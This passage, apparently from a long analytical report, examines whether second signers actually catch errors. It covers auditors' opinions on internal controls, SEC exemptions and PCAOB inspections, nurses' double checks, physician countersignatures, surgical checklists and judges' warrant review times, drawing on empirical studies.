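Both teams could be right about the companies they studied. Many of the companies exempted in 2020 were biotechnology firms with hardly any sales. They mostly spent money on research, so there was less to get wrong in their accounts. Auditors had also recently tested the exempted companies' controls, and good controls do not deteriorate in a year. Ge and her colleagues studied companies below the $75 million line, which have few staff and more often have weak controls, so a second signer has more to find.

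The check costs small companies the most relative to their size. Among 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2019 and 2023, GAO found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change. One biotechnology company expected its fees to double from $500,000 to $1 million. The exemption spares small companies this expense, but it also tends to remove the check where it would probably find the most problems.

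Raw error rates are weak evidence of whether the check works. According to SEC figures reproduced by GAO, an average of 2.5% of exempt small companies had to make a material correction to their accounts each year between 2014 and 2016, compared with 2.7% of the medium-sized companies that needed an auditor's opinion. The rate was 4% for recently listed exempt companies and 1.5% for the largest companies. Recently listed companies are younger, and the largest have bigger finance departments, so these gaps could exist with or without the opinion.

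GAO also sampled 100 companies that had corrected their accounts in 2022 and 2023. In that sample, 41 of the 56 exempt companies (73%) and 26 of the 44 others (59%) reported both ineffective controls and material weaknesses. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in seven, and GAO warns that its sample doesn't represent companies in general.

Fewer than 6% of exempt companies voluntarily bought an auditor's opinion in 2024, according to the SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026). McCallen and colleagues take similarly low numbers to mean that companies don't think the opinion is worth the money. That is probably true, but the managers who decide are the ones whose assessment the auditor would check. Ge and colleagues' estimates suggest another reason for caution, since shareholders of every exempt company save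 on fees while only shareholders of companies with undisclosed weaknesses bear the cost.

### The proposal to exempt many more companies

In May 2026 the SEC proposed raising the main threshold for the auditor's opinion to a public float of $2 billion. A company would need the opinion only after it had been above that threshold for two consecutive years and had filed public reports for at least five years. About 1,596 companies, or 26.7% of the total, would become exempt. Together with those already exempt, they would make up about 81% of reporting companies but only about 6.5% of the market's public float.

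Dropping the opinion would save the newly exempt companies roughly $350 million a year in fees, if each pays GAO's median of $219,000. The savings could be higher, because these companies are larger than those in GAO's sample. For its whole package of changes, which also reduces what most companies must disclose, the SEC estimates savings of $1.87 billion a year and costs of $73,960. The cost estimate is so small because it includes only the cost of complying with the new rules. The SEC discusses at length the risk that accounts will become less reliable, but doesn't estimate it in dollars.

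The SEC mainly responds to that risk by arguing that these companies need the check less, because they are larger and better established than the companies already exempt and more analysts and journalists follow them. It also cites the finding that the 2020 exemption did no visible harm. This is reasonable up to a point, but a biotechnology firm with no products is a poor guide to a manufacturer with a billion dollars in sales, and the SEC acknowledges that much of the other research dates from the requirement's early years. Audits have since changed in ways that may have reduced both the costs and the benefits of the extra opinion.

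Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, supports simpler categories but objects that most companies under the proposal would never have to meet the full requirements. He argues that Congress exempted newly listed companies only temporarily, to give them time to grow into those requirements. He also doubts that the SEC has the legal authority for so large a change.

The SEC had not adopted the proposal by the end of October 2026. If it does, researchers will be able to compare companies just below and just above the $2 billion line. That comparison will be a better test of the auditor's opinion at sizeable businesses than any so far, although the first misstatements may take two or three years to come to light.

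## Certified accounts compared with errors found later

When a company corrects its published accounts, researchers can look up what its executives and auditor signed before the error was found. The most useful document is usually the yearly report on internal controls required by section 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley. If weak controls let the error through, that report should have disclosed a material weakness. By counting how many reports disclosed one, researchers can test signers on real errors rather than planted ones.

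### Most companies gave no warning

Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that had restated their accounts (withdrawn and corrected them) because of errors linked to weak controls. Only 32.4% had reported a material weakness while their accounts were wrong. The others had reported that their controls were effective, and their auditors had agreed. The share that reported a weakness also fell over time.

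A company may fail to report a weakness because nobody found it or because somebody decided not to disclose it. According to Rice and Weber, companies were less likely to report a weakness if they needed outside capital, were larger, used one of the biggest audit firms or paid their auditor more for non-audit work. They were more likely to report one if they were in financial trouble, had reported weaknesses or restated accounts before, had recently changed auditors or managers, or had an auditor who put in more effort.

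The result on auditor effort suggests that looking harder helps auditors find weaknesses, although they may also work longer where they already suspect a problem. The result on outside capital seems more likely to reflect concealment, because a company about to sell shares has an obvious reason not to disclose weaknesses but no clear reason to be worse at finding them. New managers may report more weaknesses because they can blame their predecessors.

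The result on big audit firms is harder to interpret. If these firms catch the easier errors before the accounts are published, only the harder ones will lead to restatements, and the firms' clients will seem to give fewer warnings. The decline over time could have a similar explanation, since companies probably fixed their most obvious weaknesses in the first years of the rule, leaving subtler ones for later signers to find. The decline would also fit the payoff model, in which signers catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer.

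### What restatements leave out

The 32.4% figure covers only companies that later restated their accounts, so the share of all companies with weak controls that reported them could be higher or lower. A company that reports a weakness may fix it, and its auditor may test the accounts more thoroughly before signing. If reporting halved the chance of a later restatement, about 49% of all companies with weak controls would have reported them. But a reported weakness may also make people look harder for errors in old accounts. If that doubled the chance of a restatement, the share would be only about 19%.

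Comparing certified accounts with errors found later misses the most successful reviews. Management assesses the controls as they stand at the end of the year, so a company that finds a broken control in March and repairs it by December can truthfully call its controls effective. If it also corrects any errors before publishing its accounts, it never has to restate them.

Judging signers by errors found later makes them look worse than they were, because even sound controls sometimes fail. Suppose 1,000 companies have sound controls and each has a 1% chance of a misstatement, while 50 have weak controls and each has a 20% chance. Each group will produce about ten restatements, so about half of the restating companies were right to call their controls effective. Some of those companies may still admit to a weakness after the error comes out. According to *Material weakness disclosures and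 restatement announcements*, the PCAOB has argued that a restatement implies a weakness probably existed.

Even so, the warnings that companies do give seem informative. The American Accounting Association (2017) describes a study that found an association between reported material weaknesses and fraud, and that called the auditor's opinion on controls an early warning system. This association can exist even if most frauds come without a warning. Suppose 20 of 1,000 companies commit fraud, and 6 of those 20 report a weakness, as do 94 of the honest companies. Fraud is then almost four times as common among companies that report a weakness as among the rest, although 70% of the frauds come without a warning.

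### Companies that gave a warning fared worse

Rice, Weber and Wu (2015), in *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, studied 659 companies that restated their accounts between late 2004 and 2010 to find out what happened to those that had not reported weaknesses in their controls. Of the 659, 134 had reported material weaknesses beforehand and 525 had not, according to the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*. When they restated, 314 of the 525 acknowledged that their controls had been weak. So 20% of all the restating companies had given a warning, or 30% of those that ever admitted to a weakness.

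The researchers found no sign that companies were penalized for failing to report weaknesses. Companies that had reported them were 5 to 10% more likely to face a class action than those that had not, and 6 to 9% more likely to change auditors. They were also 15 to 26% more likely to replace their chief executive or finance chief within a year of the restatement. SEC action was about 6% more likely, though the evidence was weaker. These estimates account for the size and length of the misstatement and the fall in share price. Companies that had reported weaknesses also did no better in cases that showed signs of deliberate misreporting.

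Rice and colleagues think that reporting a weakness makes it hard for managers to claim later that they did not know about it. Anyone suing them can point to the company's own report. This gives managers an incentive not to know about weaknesses, as the payoff model predicts when the law punishes only knowing approval. That incentive would help explain why most companies that restate their accounts had earlier called their controls effective.

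Another possible explanation is that companies that reported weaknesses had worse problems in ways the researchers could not measure. A board that replaces its finance chief after learning of weak controls may also be doing its job, which would mean the warning worked.

The study compares only companies that ended up restating, so it doesn't show that honest reporting leaves managers worse off overall. Suppose chief executives lose their jobs after 50% of restatements if the company gave a warning and 40% if it did not. If giving a warning cuts the chance of a restatement from 10% to 5%, an executive who warns has a 2.5% chance of losing the job this way, compared with 4% for one who doesn't. Reporting a weakness also has immediate costs, such as a lower share price, so nobody can tell from these data which choice is better for the executive.

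### Few charges for false certificates

Executives rarely face charges for certifying false accounts. In *Unflexed Muscle*, Steinberg and Steinberg (2025) examined more than two decades of SEC cases and found that enforcement against the chief executives and finance chiefs of the large companies in the S&P 500 was "nearly nonexistent". In a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2025), they write that the SEC brought fewer than two dozen certification cases against executives between 2020 and 2024. It brought 1,367 enforcement actions of all kinds in 2023 and 2024 alone. The executives it charged mostly ran small companies.

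Steinberg and Steinberg argue that the rule covers careless certification as well as deliberate lies. Yet the SEC has never brought a case based only on a careless certificate, and they found just one case based only on a knowingly false certificate. The SEC usually alleges fraud and adds a charge over the certificate. In a 2004 case involving Cedric Kushner Promotions, it alleged that the chief executive had signed the annual report and the certificate without reading either. But a lawyer cited in *SEC Brings Another Certification Enforcement* (2004) thought the alleged conduct was so bad that the SEC would probably have sued anyway.

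Criminal cases are rare too. Madigan writes in *SOX* that only a handful of cases under the Act had reached court after four years. In an early test of the criminal charge, a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy, the former chief executive of the healthcare company HealthSouth. One observer quoted in The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected* thought prosecutors would learn to bring fewer charges and concentrate on the strongest.

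We can roughly estimate *q*, the chance in the payoff model that somebody traces a missed error to the signer, from these figures. About 6,000 companies file reports with the SEC. If 2.5% of them make a material correction each year, roughly the rate in the SEC's figures for 2014 to 2016, there would be 750 corrections in five years. With fewer than 24 cases, at most about 3% of those corrections would have led to a certification charge. That is below the 5% used for *q* in the payoff model's opening example, in which the signer did not read.

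That estimate leaves out most of what executives have to fear, including fraud charges, shareholder lawsuits and dismissal, which they can face with or without a certificate. Executives may well worry about errors when they sign, but the certificate itself probably adds little to that worry, at least at large companies.

### Inspections of audit files

PCAOB inspectors can find inadequate audits before any error in the accounts comes to light. They choose some of a firm's audits and examine parts of the work. If the auditor signed the opinion without enough evidence, the inspectors record a "Part I.A deficiency", named after a section of their report. In PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), for example, inspectors criticise the audit of a company that makes everyday consumer goods. The auditors had not tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices the company used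 to record revenue in some of its businesses. If those prices had been wrong, the auditors could easily have approved the accounts anyway.

Inspectors visit the six largest US audit firms every year. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency.

| Audit firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
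|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The Big Four firms audit companies that make up about 80% of the US stock market by value. Taking the four firms together, inspectors found deficiencies in 26% of the audits they examined in 2023, 20% the next year and only 8% in 2025. The share was 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, so part of the recent fall reverses an earlier rise. For all inspected firms, the rate fell from 46% in 2023 to 39% in 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025) reports that inspectors found problems in about half the audits they examined at eight mid-sized firms in 2024. In October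 2026, PCAOB staff said that audits had continued to improve in 2025 across a broad range of firms (Bramwell, 2026, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*).

These rates don't describe audits in general, because inspectors mostly choose the ones they consider risky. Of the 64 Deloitte audits they examined in 2025, they chose 48 for their risk and 12 at random. A special team that looks at emerging topics chose the other four. All the deficient Deloitte audits in 2024 and 2025 were among those chosen for risk. But only 24 were chosen at random over the two years, which is too few to be reassuring. If 12% of all Deloitte's audits were deficient, a random sample of 24 would still include no deficient audits about one time in 20. Inspectors also examine only part of each audit, so they may miss deficiencies in the rest.

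A deficient audit doesn't mean the accounts were wrong, either. Inspectors found deficiencies in 39 of the 312 audits they inspected at the six firms in 2025. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) points out that only one of the 312 led to a restatement. The center represents the audit industry, but the point is fair. In most of the 39, the company may have prepared its accounts correctly, so the auditor did no harm by checking too little. Inspectors may also have missed some misstatements, because they see the auditor's records and the company's public filings but not its books.

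### Whether the sharp fall is real

Some of the improvement in 2025 may reflect a more lenient regulator. George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, calculates in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that the recent trend would have given the Big Four a rate of 14 to 17% in 2025. He puts the odds of the fall to 8% being a fluke at about 1 in 14,000. Since President Trump returned to office, the SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Audit firms can ask the board to remove findings from a draft report, and Kramer suspects that some succeeded, though he admits this is speculation because the process is confidential.

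Other evidence on whether US audits have improved is mixed. The regulator's acting chair described improvements in the preliminary 2025 results before the new chair took office in February 2026, and EY attributes its improvement to spending $1 billion on technology and staff. But in 2025 the PCAOB completed 28 disciplinary cases over audits before its previous chair left in July and only five afterwards, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026). Worldwide, the share of inspected listed-company audits with at least one finding has risen since 2022 and rose again in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. It would be a little surprising if audits had improved so much in the US while getting worse elsewhere, though countries inspect differently.

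Later restatements should help settle the question. The audits inspected in 2025 mostly covered accounts for 2024, and many of the errors in those accounts should be found in the next year or two. Future inspection rates may help less, because the PCAOB's new chair plans to change how inspections work (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*).

### Whether inspections make auditors check more

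In theory, inspections have a clear advantage over penalties for missed errors, because an inspector can fault an auditor for not checking even if the accounts turn out to be right. The incentive to check therefore need not weaken as errors become rarer. In the payoff model, 20 minutes of reading costs the signer $60. If inspectors examine one file in 20 and can tell whether the signer read it, a penalty of just over $1,200 for not reading makes reading worthwhile at any error rate. Without inspections, the penalty for a missed error has to exceed about $214,000 when only 0.2% of files are flawed.

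DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, tested whether auditors respond to inspections. Between 2005 and 2009, auditors reported fewer and fewer weak controls, while more companies with misstated accounts received clean opinions on their controls. In 2010 the PCAOB told its inspectors to look harder at the evidence behind those opinions. DeFond and Lennox followed audit firms over time, comparing those that inspectors criticised more with those they criticised less. When inspectors found more deficiencies in a firm's work on controls, the firm went on to report weak controls more often. It also charged higher fees, presumably because it was doing more work.

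A frightened auditor might report more weaknesses everywhere, including where the controls are sound. DeFond and Lennox therefore looked at clients whose accounts were misstated at the time, and found that auditors gave more of these clients adverse opinions too. This is good evidence that auditors caught more of the real problems, but it doesn't show how many companies with sound controls also received adverse opinions.

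Earlier research had mostly found little evidence that inspections improve US audits. In interviews, auditors have complained that inspectors often punish reasonable differences of judgment, which the PCAOB denies. McCallen and colleagues found that the recovery in audit fees from 2011 did not make accounts more reliable. Both results could be right if inspections led auditors to give more warnings about weak controls but companies were slow to fix them. Inspectors also judge audits mainly from auditors' records, which may encourage paperwork.

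## Clinical double checks and co-signatures under observation

In a hospital, researchers can watch a nurse carry out a check and then compare the drug the patient received with the prescription. Inspectors who want to know whether an auditor checked a figure have to rely on the auditor's files.

### Independent and primed checks

A second nurse can check a drug in two ways. In an independent check, the second nurse reads the prescription, works out the dose and examines the syringe without knowing what the first nurse found, and then the two compare answers. In a primed check, the first nurse tells the second nurse the answer beforehand, perhaps by holding up a syringe and saying it contains 3 ml of paracetamol.

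Suppose each nurse, working alone, would get 200 doses in 10,000 wrong. Suppose also that they work independently, their mistakes are unrelated, and they correctly resolve every disagreement. A wrong dose then gets through only when both reach the same wrong answer, which happens at most 4 times in 10,000. In a primed check, if the second nurse accepts nine in ten of the first nurse's wrong answers, 180 of the 200 wrong doses reach a patient. People often accept wrong answers that sound right, as the clinicians misled by AI did.

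Working separately doesn't help two nurses catch a mistake that both are bound to make. If the prescription orders ten times the right dose, both will arrive at that dose even if they calculate perfectly, and the error will get through unless one of them knows the drug well enough to object.

On the patient's chart, both kinds of check leave the same two signatures.

### Watching 5,140 doses

For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook, Li and colleagues had observers follow 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients in a Sydney children's hospital. The observers had nursing or pharmacy qualifications and could not see the children's medication charts. Later, a reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked compared what each nurse gave with the order on the chart.

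Hospital policy required an independent check for most drugs and described each nurse's role in detail, with a flow chart. For lower-risk products such as skin creams and vitamins, nurses could decide whether to do one.

| | Check required | Check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Independent check | 36 (1.0%) | 7 (0.4%) |
| Primed check | 3,296 (92.5%) | 409 (25.9%) |
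| Incomplete or no check | 231 (6.5%) | 1,161 (73.6%) |
| Errors per 100 doses with a double check | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses without one | 71 | 37 |

The error rates look alarming because the researchers counted every departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except doses given early or late. One dose could involve several errors, some of them trivial.

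These errors remained after any check, so double-checked doses should have contained fewer of them if second nurses were catching mistakes. Where policy required a check, the study found no clear reduction. After adjusting for differences between nurses, patients and circumstances, Westbrook and her team estimated that a double check lowered the odds of an error by 11%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. They also found no evidence that double-checking made errors less serious.

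The required checks probably did not remove most errors, but they may have removed some. The comparison is imprecise because only 231 doses went without a full check. Nurses may also have skipped the check when a dose was easy to get right, and they may have prepared doses less carefully when they knew a colleague would check them. If they were less careful, the second nurse may have caught some errors, but only ones that the rule had contributed to.

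The study included only 43 independent checks, so it provides almost no evidence about them beyond how rare they can be in a hospital that requires them, even with an observer watching.

Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, or 7.9 minutes for intravenous drugs, not counting the time the first nurse spent looking for someone to do it. Westbrook and colleagues estimate that the hospital spent about 133 nurse-hours a day on checking, at a cost of A$2.7 million a year. An administrator who saw only the signatures and time logs would have had good reason to think the policy was working.

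### Checks that nobody required

Double checks looked more useful when nurses chose to do them. Where policy left the decision to the nurse, the odds of an error were 29% lower with a double check (confidence interval 5% to 46%). Most of the difference came from wrong doses, which occurred at a rate of 17.3 per 100 doses with a second check and 29.0 without one.

Nearly all these voluntary checks were primed too, so priming alone cannot explain why the required checks had so little effect. A nurse who asks for help because a dose looks odd gives a colleague a reason to look properly, and the colleague isn't repeating a routine check for the thirtieth time that day. Nurses with less than two years' experience asked for checks more often, which suggests that doubt played a part.

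But the nurses also chose which doses to have checked, and that choice may account for some or all of the difference. They asked for a second check more often when they were not multitasking and after 6 p.m. The researchers adjusted for these and other recorded differences, but they could not adjust for everything the nurses knew about the drug or the child, or for how careful each nurse was on a given day. A nurse careful enough to ask for a check that was not required may also have prepared the dose more carefully. But if nurses mostly asked for help with doses they were likely to get wrong, the checks did more good than the figures show.

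If the checks accounted for the whole difference, every 100 checks prevented 8 errors. At 6.4 minutes a check, the second nurse spent 80 minutes for each error prevented. That is worthwhile for a dangerous overdose but not for a slightly wrong amount of cream.

A few hospitals have made double checks optional. Westbrook and her co-authors describe an outpatient cancer centre in Singapore that did so after failing to get its nurses to check independently. Staff reported six to eight errors a year before the change and four a year afterwards. The drop is only mildly reassuring, because reported errors may be a small fraction of the total, and with one nurse instead of two, fewer people can notice and report them.

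### How two signatures become one check

The Sydney nurses had clear instructions to work independently but almost never did. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* (Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues, 2024) helps to explain why. Sutherland, a pharmacist, spent 230 hours watching staff in three children's units in northern England. Most medicines there required an independent second check, and two registered nurses had to sign for them. Usually, one nurse talked the other through the preparation instead. A nurse described a colleague showing her the bottle and naming the drug and the volume, "and the other person just says, yes or no".

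Nurses didn't have enough time or colleagues to do every check as the policy described, but they still needed the second signature, and a primed check was the quickest way to get it. Some also thought independent checks were pointless for familiar drugs and patients. One said of a repeated dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". That is sensible if somebody really did check it on Wednesday, but otherwise successive shifts can repeat a wrong dose, adding two signatures each time.

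Some of the rules did not make sense to the staff who had to follow them. An asthma inhaler needed one nurse, but the same inhaler with a yellow spacer attached needed two. No law required a second check for oral medicines, but when a medication safety nurse at one hospital asked the children's service whether it wanted to drop the check, the service said no. Sutherland and colleagues call the checks they saw "performative at best", and report that some staff suspected the policy served the organisation's need for control more than the nurses' needs.

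Barcode scanning, one way to enforce a second check, did not solve the problem. Nurses had to scan the drug and the patient's wristband, but spilt medicine made the labels unreadable and the wristband printers often failed. One nurse admitted overriding the scanner and signing manually to avoid delaying treatment. The study relies largely on a single observer's notes and does not count errors, so it cannot show whether these shortcuts harmed anyone. Its findings do fit the Sydney figures closely.

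Two signers may not agree on what their signatures confirm. Furniss, Lyons and colleagues (2018), in *Procedural and documentation variations in intravenous infusion administration*, studied drips and infusion pumps in 16 English hospital trusts. One trust's policy required the second signer to confirm the patient, the drug and the pump settings, but nurses in a focus group thought they were confirming only the contents of the bag or syringe. Two nurses could therefore sign honestly even if the pump was running at ten times the right speed.

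Pharmacists at that trust wanted to replace "second checker" with "second administrator" to make clear that both nurses were equally accountable. Furniss and colleagues did not observe double checks systematically, and the disagreement emerged in one group discussion, so nobody knows how common such misunderstandings are. But only one of the 16 trusts had a separate policy appendix explaining what an independent check involved.

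*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies of whether nurses follow double-checking rules and what might persuade them to. One, in a British children's hospital, broke the procedure into 15 steps. Nurses followed 11 of them at least 90% of the time, but the second nurse worked out the dose independently in only 30% of cases. That step requires the most thought from the second nurse, and it may also matter most, since double checks caught only a third of the wrong doses in the simulated sepsis case by Douglass and colleagues.

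Across the studies in the review, nurses were more likely to double-check drugs they considered dangerous, and less likely when they knew the drug or the patient well, when the ward was busy or when nobody was free to help. In the payoff model, too, people check where they expect errors to be likely or serious. A rule that covers seven doses in ten, as Sydney's did, requires nurses to set that judgment aside for most doses.

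Junior nurses also hesitate to challenge senior ones. Westbrook and her team report that some second nurses in the sepsis simulation wrongly reassured a colleague who had voiced a concern, or hurried her along. A second checker can therefore reduce the chance of catching an error.

Reminders, training with feedback, and audits that use barcode records seem to improve compliance, but Zhao and colleagues found few evaluations, and the results were inconsistent. They also note that researchers often count a documented second check as compliance. A training course could therefore raise measured compliance by producing more signatures, without anyone doing an extra calculation.

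### Doctors who countersign

A nurse's double check at least happens before the patient gets the drug, but doctors often countersign afterwards. A supervisor may sign a trainee's note hours after the trainee has acted on it, and a doctor may sign a telephone order after a nurse has carried it out. An error caught at that point can be corrected in the next dose but not in the one already given, and the late signature mainly serves to establish who is responsible.

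Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, generally pays a supervising doctor for a patient seen by a trainee only if the doctor records having taken part in the care. A countersignature under the words "Agree with above" is not enough.

Some supervisors check much more than their signatures show. *Attending Physician Remote Access of the Electronic Health Record* (Martin et al., 2017) surveyed senior doctors who had just finished a period supervising trainees on the general wards of a Chicago teaching hospital. The survey covered 59 of 71 such periods. In 92% of the 59, the supervisor reported finding information in the electronic record, while away from the ward, that the trainees had not adequately passed on. In 25%, this happened at least three times a week. In just over half, the supervisor had phoned the team on duty to change a patient's treatment immediately.

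The supervisors looked at more records on the day after a patient's admission, when the diagnosis was often still uncertain, and checked more closely when they had doubts about a trainee. One used the phrase "trust but verify" and described checking at random and saying nothing if all was well. The signed notes don't show this checking, so a supervisor who adds one line to a trainee's note may have spent an hour on the record the night before or may not have opened it.

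These are the doctors' own accounts, and people may remember the errors they caught better than the ones they missed. Martin and colleagues did not measure countersigning or count the errors supervisors missed. To test whether countersigning catches errors, researchers would need to find the errors in a set of notes before the supervisor saw them, then check which ones remained after the supervisor signed. The same test would work for insurance doctors who sign denials.

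*How often do physicians review medication charts on ward rounds?* (Looi and Black, 2008) is a rare study of senior doctors who did not know anyone was watching. Looi, a junior doctor who covered for absent colleagues at Auckland City Hospital, went on ward rounds with 21 consultants over 26 weeks. She noted whether each consultant looked at the patient's medication chart for at least 15 seconds. No rule required the consultants to sign the chart.

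The general physicians looked at the chart for 77% of patients on routine rounds and 65% on rounds of newly admitted patients, though the difference could be due to chance. Individual consultants ranged from 41% to 100%. In the two specialties where consultants never saw more than eight patients on a round, they looked at 88% of charts, compared with 61% in the busier specialties. Workload doesn't fully explain the variation, because a kidney specialist with 16 patients looked at 87%. On liver transplant rounds, several consultants attended, but only one took responsibility for the chart and looked at it 87% of the time. Making one person responsible may help stop colleagues from relying on one another, although doctors also have good reason to be careful with patients on transplant drugs.

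If Auckland had required consultants to sign every chart, its records would probably have shown nearly 100% compliance, but the study does not show how many of the extra charts they would have read. It also does not show how many errors they caught in the charts they did read. Looi and Black did not count errors, and 15 seconds is enough to spot a dangerous drug only if the reader knows what to look for.

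Chart-review rules for nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced training in diagnosis and prescribing, are an even weaker way to catch errors. Several US states have had such rules, which require a physician to periodically review a share of the nurse practitioner's patient charts. If the physician reviews 10% of the charts and catches 70% of the errors in them, the review catches 7% of all errors, and most of the affected patients have already gone home. Any larger benefit would have to come from nurse practitioners learning from the comments or taking more care because someone might read their notes.

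Many states have since let nurse practitioners work without a physician's oversight. Traczynski and Udalova (2018) compared states that made this change at different times and found that people then had more routine check-ups and made fewer emergency visits for conditions that good primary care can manage. The oversight was therefore unlikely to have been preventing much harm. But the states removed much more than chart review, and the benefit of seeing someone sooner may have masked some additional mistakes. The study measured visits and health, so it doesn't show how many errors physicians had been finding in the charts.

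### Trainees' scans

Radiology departments come closer to recording what the second person finds. At night, a trainee often reads a scan and the emergency doctors act on the trainee's report. A specialist later looks at the same images and issues the final report. Many departments log any disagreement, grade how serious it is and tell the treating doctor if the patient may need different care.

The specialist has the original images, whereas a supervisor who signs a note may have only the trainee's description of a patient. A specialist who approved everything unread would also stand out, because the log would show no disagreements. Hospitals could add the same safeguard against the crudest rubber-stamping to notes and telephone orders by recording what supervisors changed before they signed.

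The log still doesn't give a detection rate, because it leaves out the errors that specialists missed, and the trainee may have been right in some of the disagreements. A specialist who reads the trainee's report before looking at the images is also primed by it. A department could measure the effect of this priming by having another specialist read a random sample of scans without seeing either report.

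### Surgical checklists

In an operating theatre, the whole team can take part in the sign-off. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and the number of sponges. Staff confirm the items aloud in three stages: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room.

In *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (2009), Haynes, Weiser and colleagues tested a checklist in eight hospitals around the world. Of 3,733 patients who had surgery before the hospitals introduced it, 1.5% died in hospital and 11.0% had a major complication. Of 3,955 patients afterwards, 0.8% died in hospital and 7.0% had a major complication.

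Part of the gain probably came from antibiotics. The share of patients who got them at the right time rose from 56% to 83%. At one hospital it rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. At another hospital, staff carried out all six tracked safety steps for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The team may have worked better together after introducing themselves and discussing the operation, or something unrelated to the checklist may have changed. The study had no comparison hospitals that could help show which. Staff may also have done better work because they knew they were being studied, although results were similar whether or not an observer was in the room.

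A much larger test soon followed in Ontario, where the health ministry required hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a surgical checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared the three months before and the three months after 101 hospitals each adopted a checklist, covering more than 200,000 operations. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

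The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death ran from 20% lower to 3% higher. That rules out anything like the halving of deaths in the first trial, but not a smaller benefit. If the small fall in deaths was real and due to the checklist, it would mean about 64 fewer deaths among the 106,370 patients who had surgery after it was introduced.

PSNet's *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014) mentions one explanation, that Ontario had less room to improve because its death rate was already as low as the rate earlier studies reached with a checklist. But about 61% of the Ontario operations were day surgery, compared with about 10% in the eight-hospital trial. Among Ontario's inpatients, the death rate was 1.71% before the checklist, higher than the trial's starting rate, and it fell only to 1.58%.

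Another possible explanation is that staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Ontario hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations from mid-2010, but these figures were self-reported. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) found a large gap between records and practice when it compared video of 45 operations at a Copenhagen hospital with the patients' electronic records. Staff had completed 89% of the checklist items according to the records, but only 47% on the video. The median check before the first cut covered eight items in about 42 seconds. The study counted only items that somebody said aloud, so it missed any silent checks, but saying things aloud is much of the checklist's purpose.

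Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. The first trial might suggest that the checklist cuts deaths by 47% when staff use it fully. If so, and if Ontario had a similar completion rate, deaths there would have fallen by about 18% overall, which is just within the range consistent with the Ontario data. At the Dutch hospital, deaths fell only among patients whose checklists were complete. But staff probably had less time for the checklist in emergencies, when patients are more likely to die anyway.

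Lucian Leape, a former surgeon and pioneer of patient-safety research, favours a version of this explanation. In an editorial quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*, he argued that the checklist "was not actually used". In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015), he said its real purpose is to make everyone in the room feel responsible for the patient's safety, and that Ontario's hospitals lacked the support and training needed for this. He may be right, but 97 of the 101 hospitals told the researchers they had run an educational programme or made some other special effort. Hospitals that adopted the checklist earlier, and were presumably keener on it, did no better than later adopters.

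Atul Gawande, a co-author of the eight-hospital trial, also suspects that a government mandate does little unless surgical teams change how they work. In The Incidental Economist's *When checklists work and when they don't*, he compares the Ontario study to a drug trial in which nobody knows whether the patients took the drug. He contrasts Ontario with Scotland, which introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a systematic review, reports a study of more than five million Scottish hospital admissions in which the checklist was associated with a 36.6% relative fall in surgical deaths. Non-surgical patients saw no similar improvement, so a general improvement in hospital care is unlikely to explain the fall. Other parts of the safety programme could still account for much of it.

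## Review times and approval rates in warrants and automated decisions

Police officers in Utah apply for search warrants through a computer system that logs, to the second, when a judge opens an application and when the judge decides. These logs show how long each review took, which hospital records rarely do when two nurses sign for a drug. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) uses them to study 33,465 applications from March 2017 to January 2020.

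The median review took about three minutes, and one in ten took a minute or less. Judges approved 93% of applications at the first attempt and 98% in the end, excluding those that officers withdrew.

### What the clock measures

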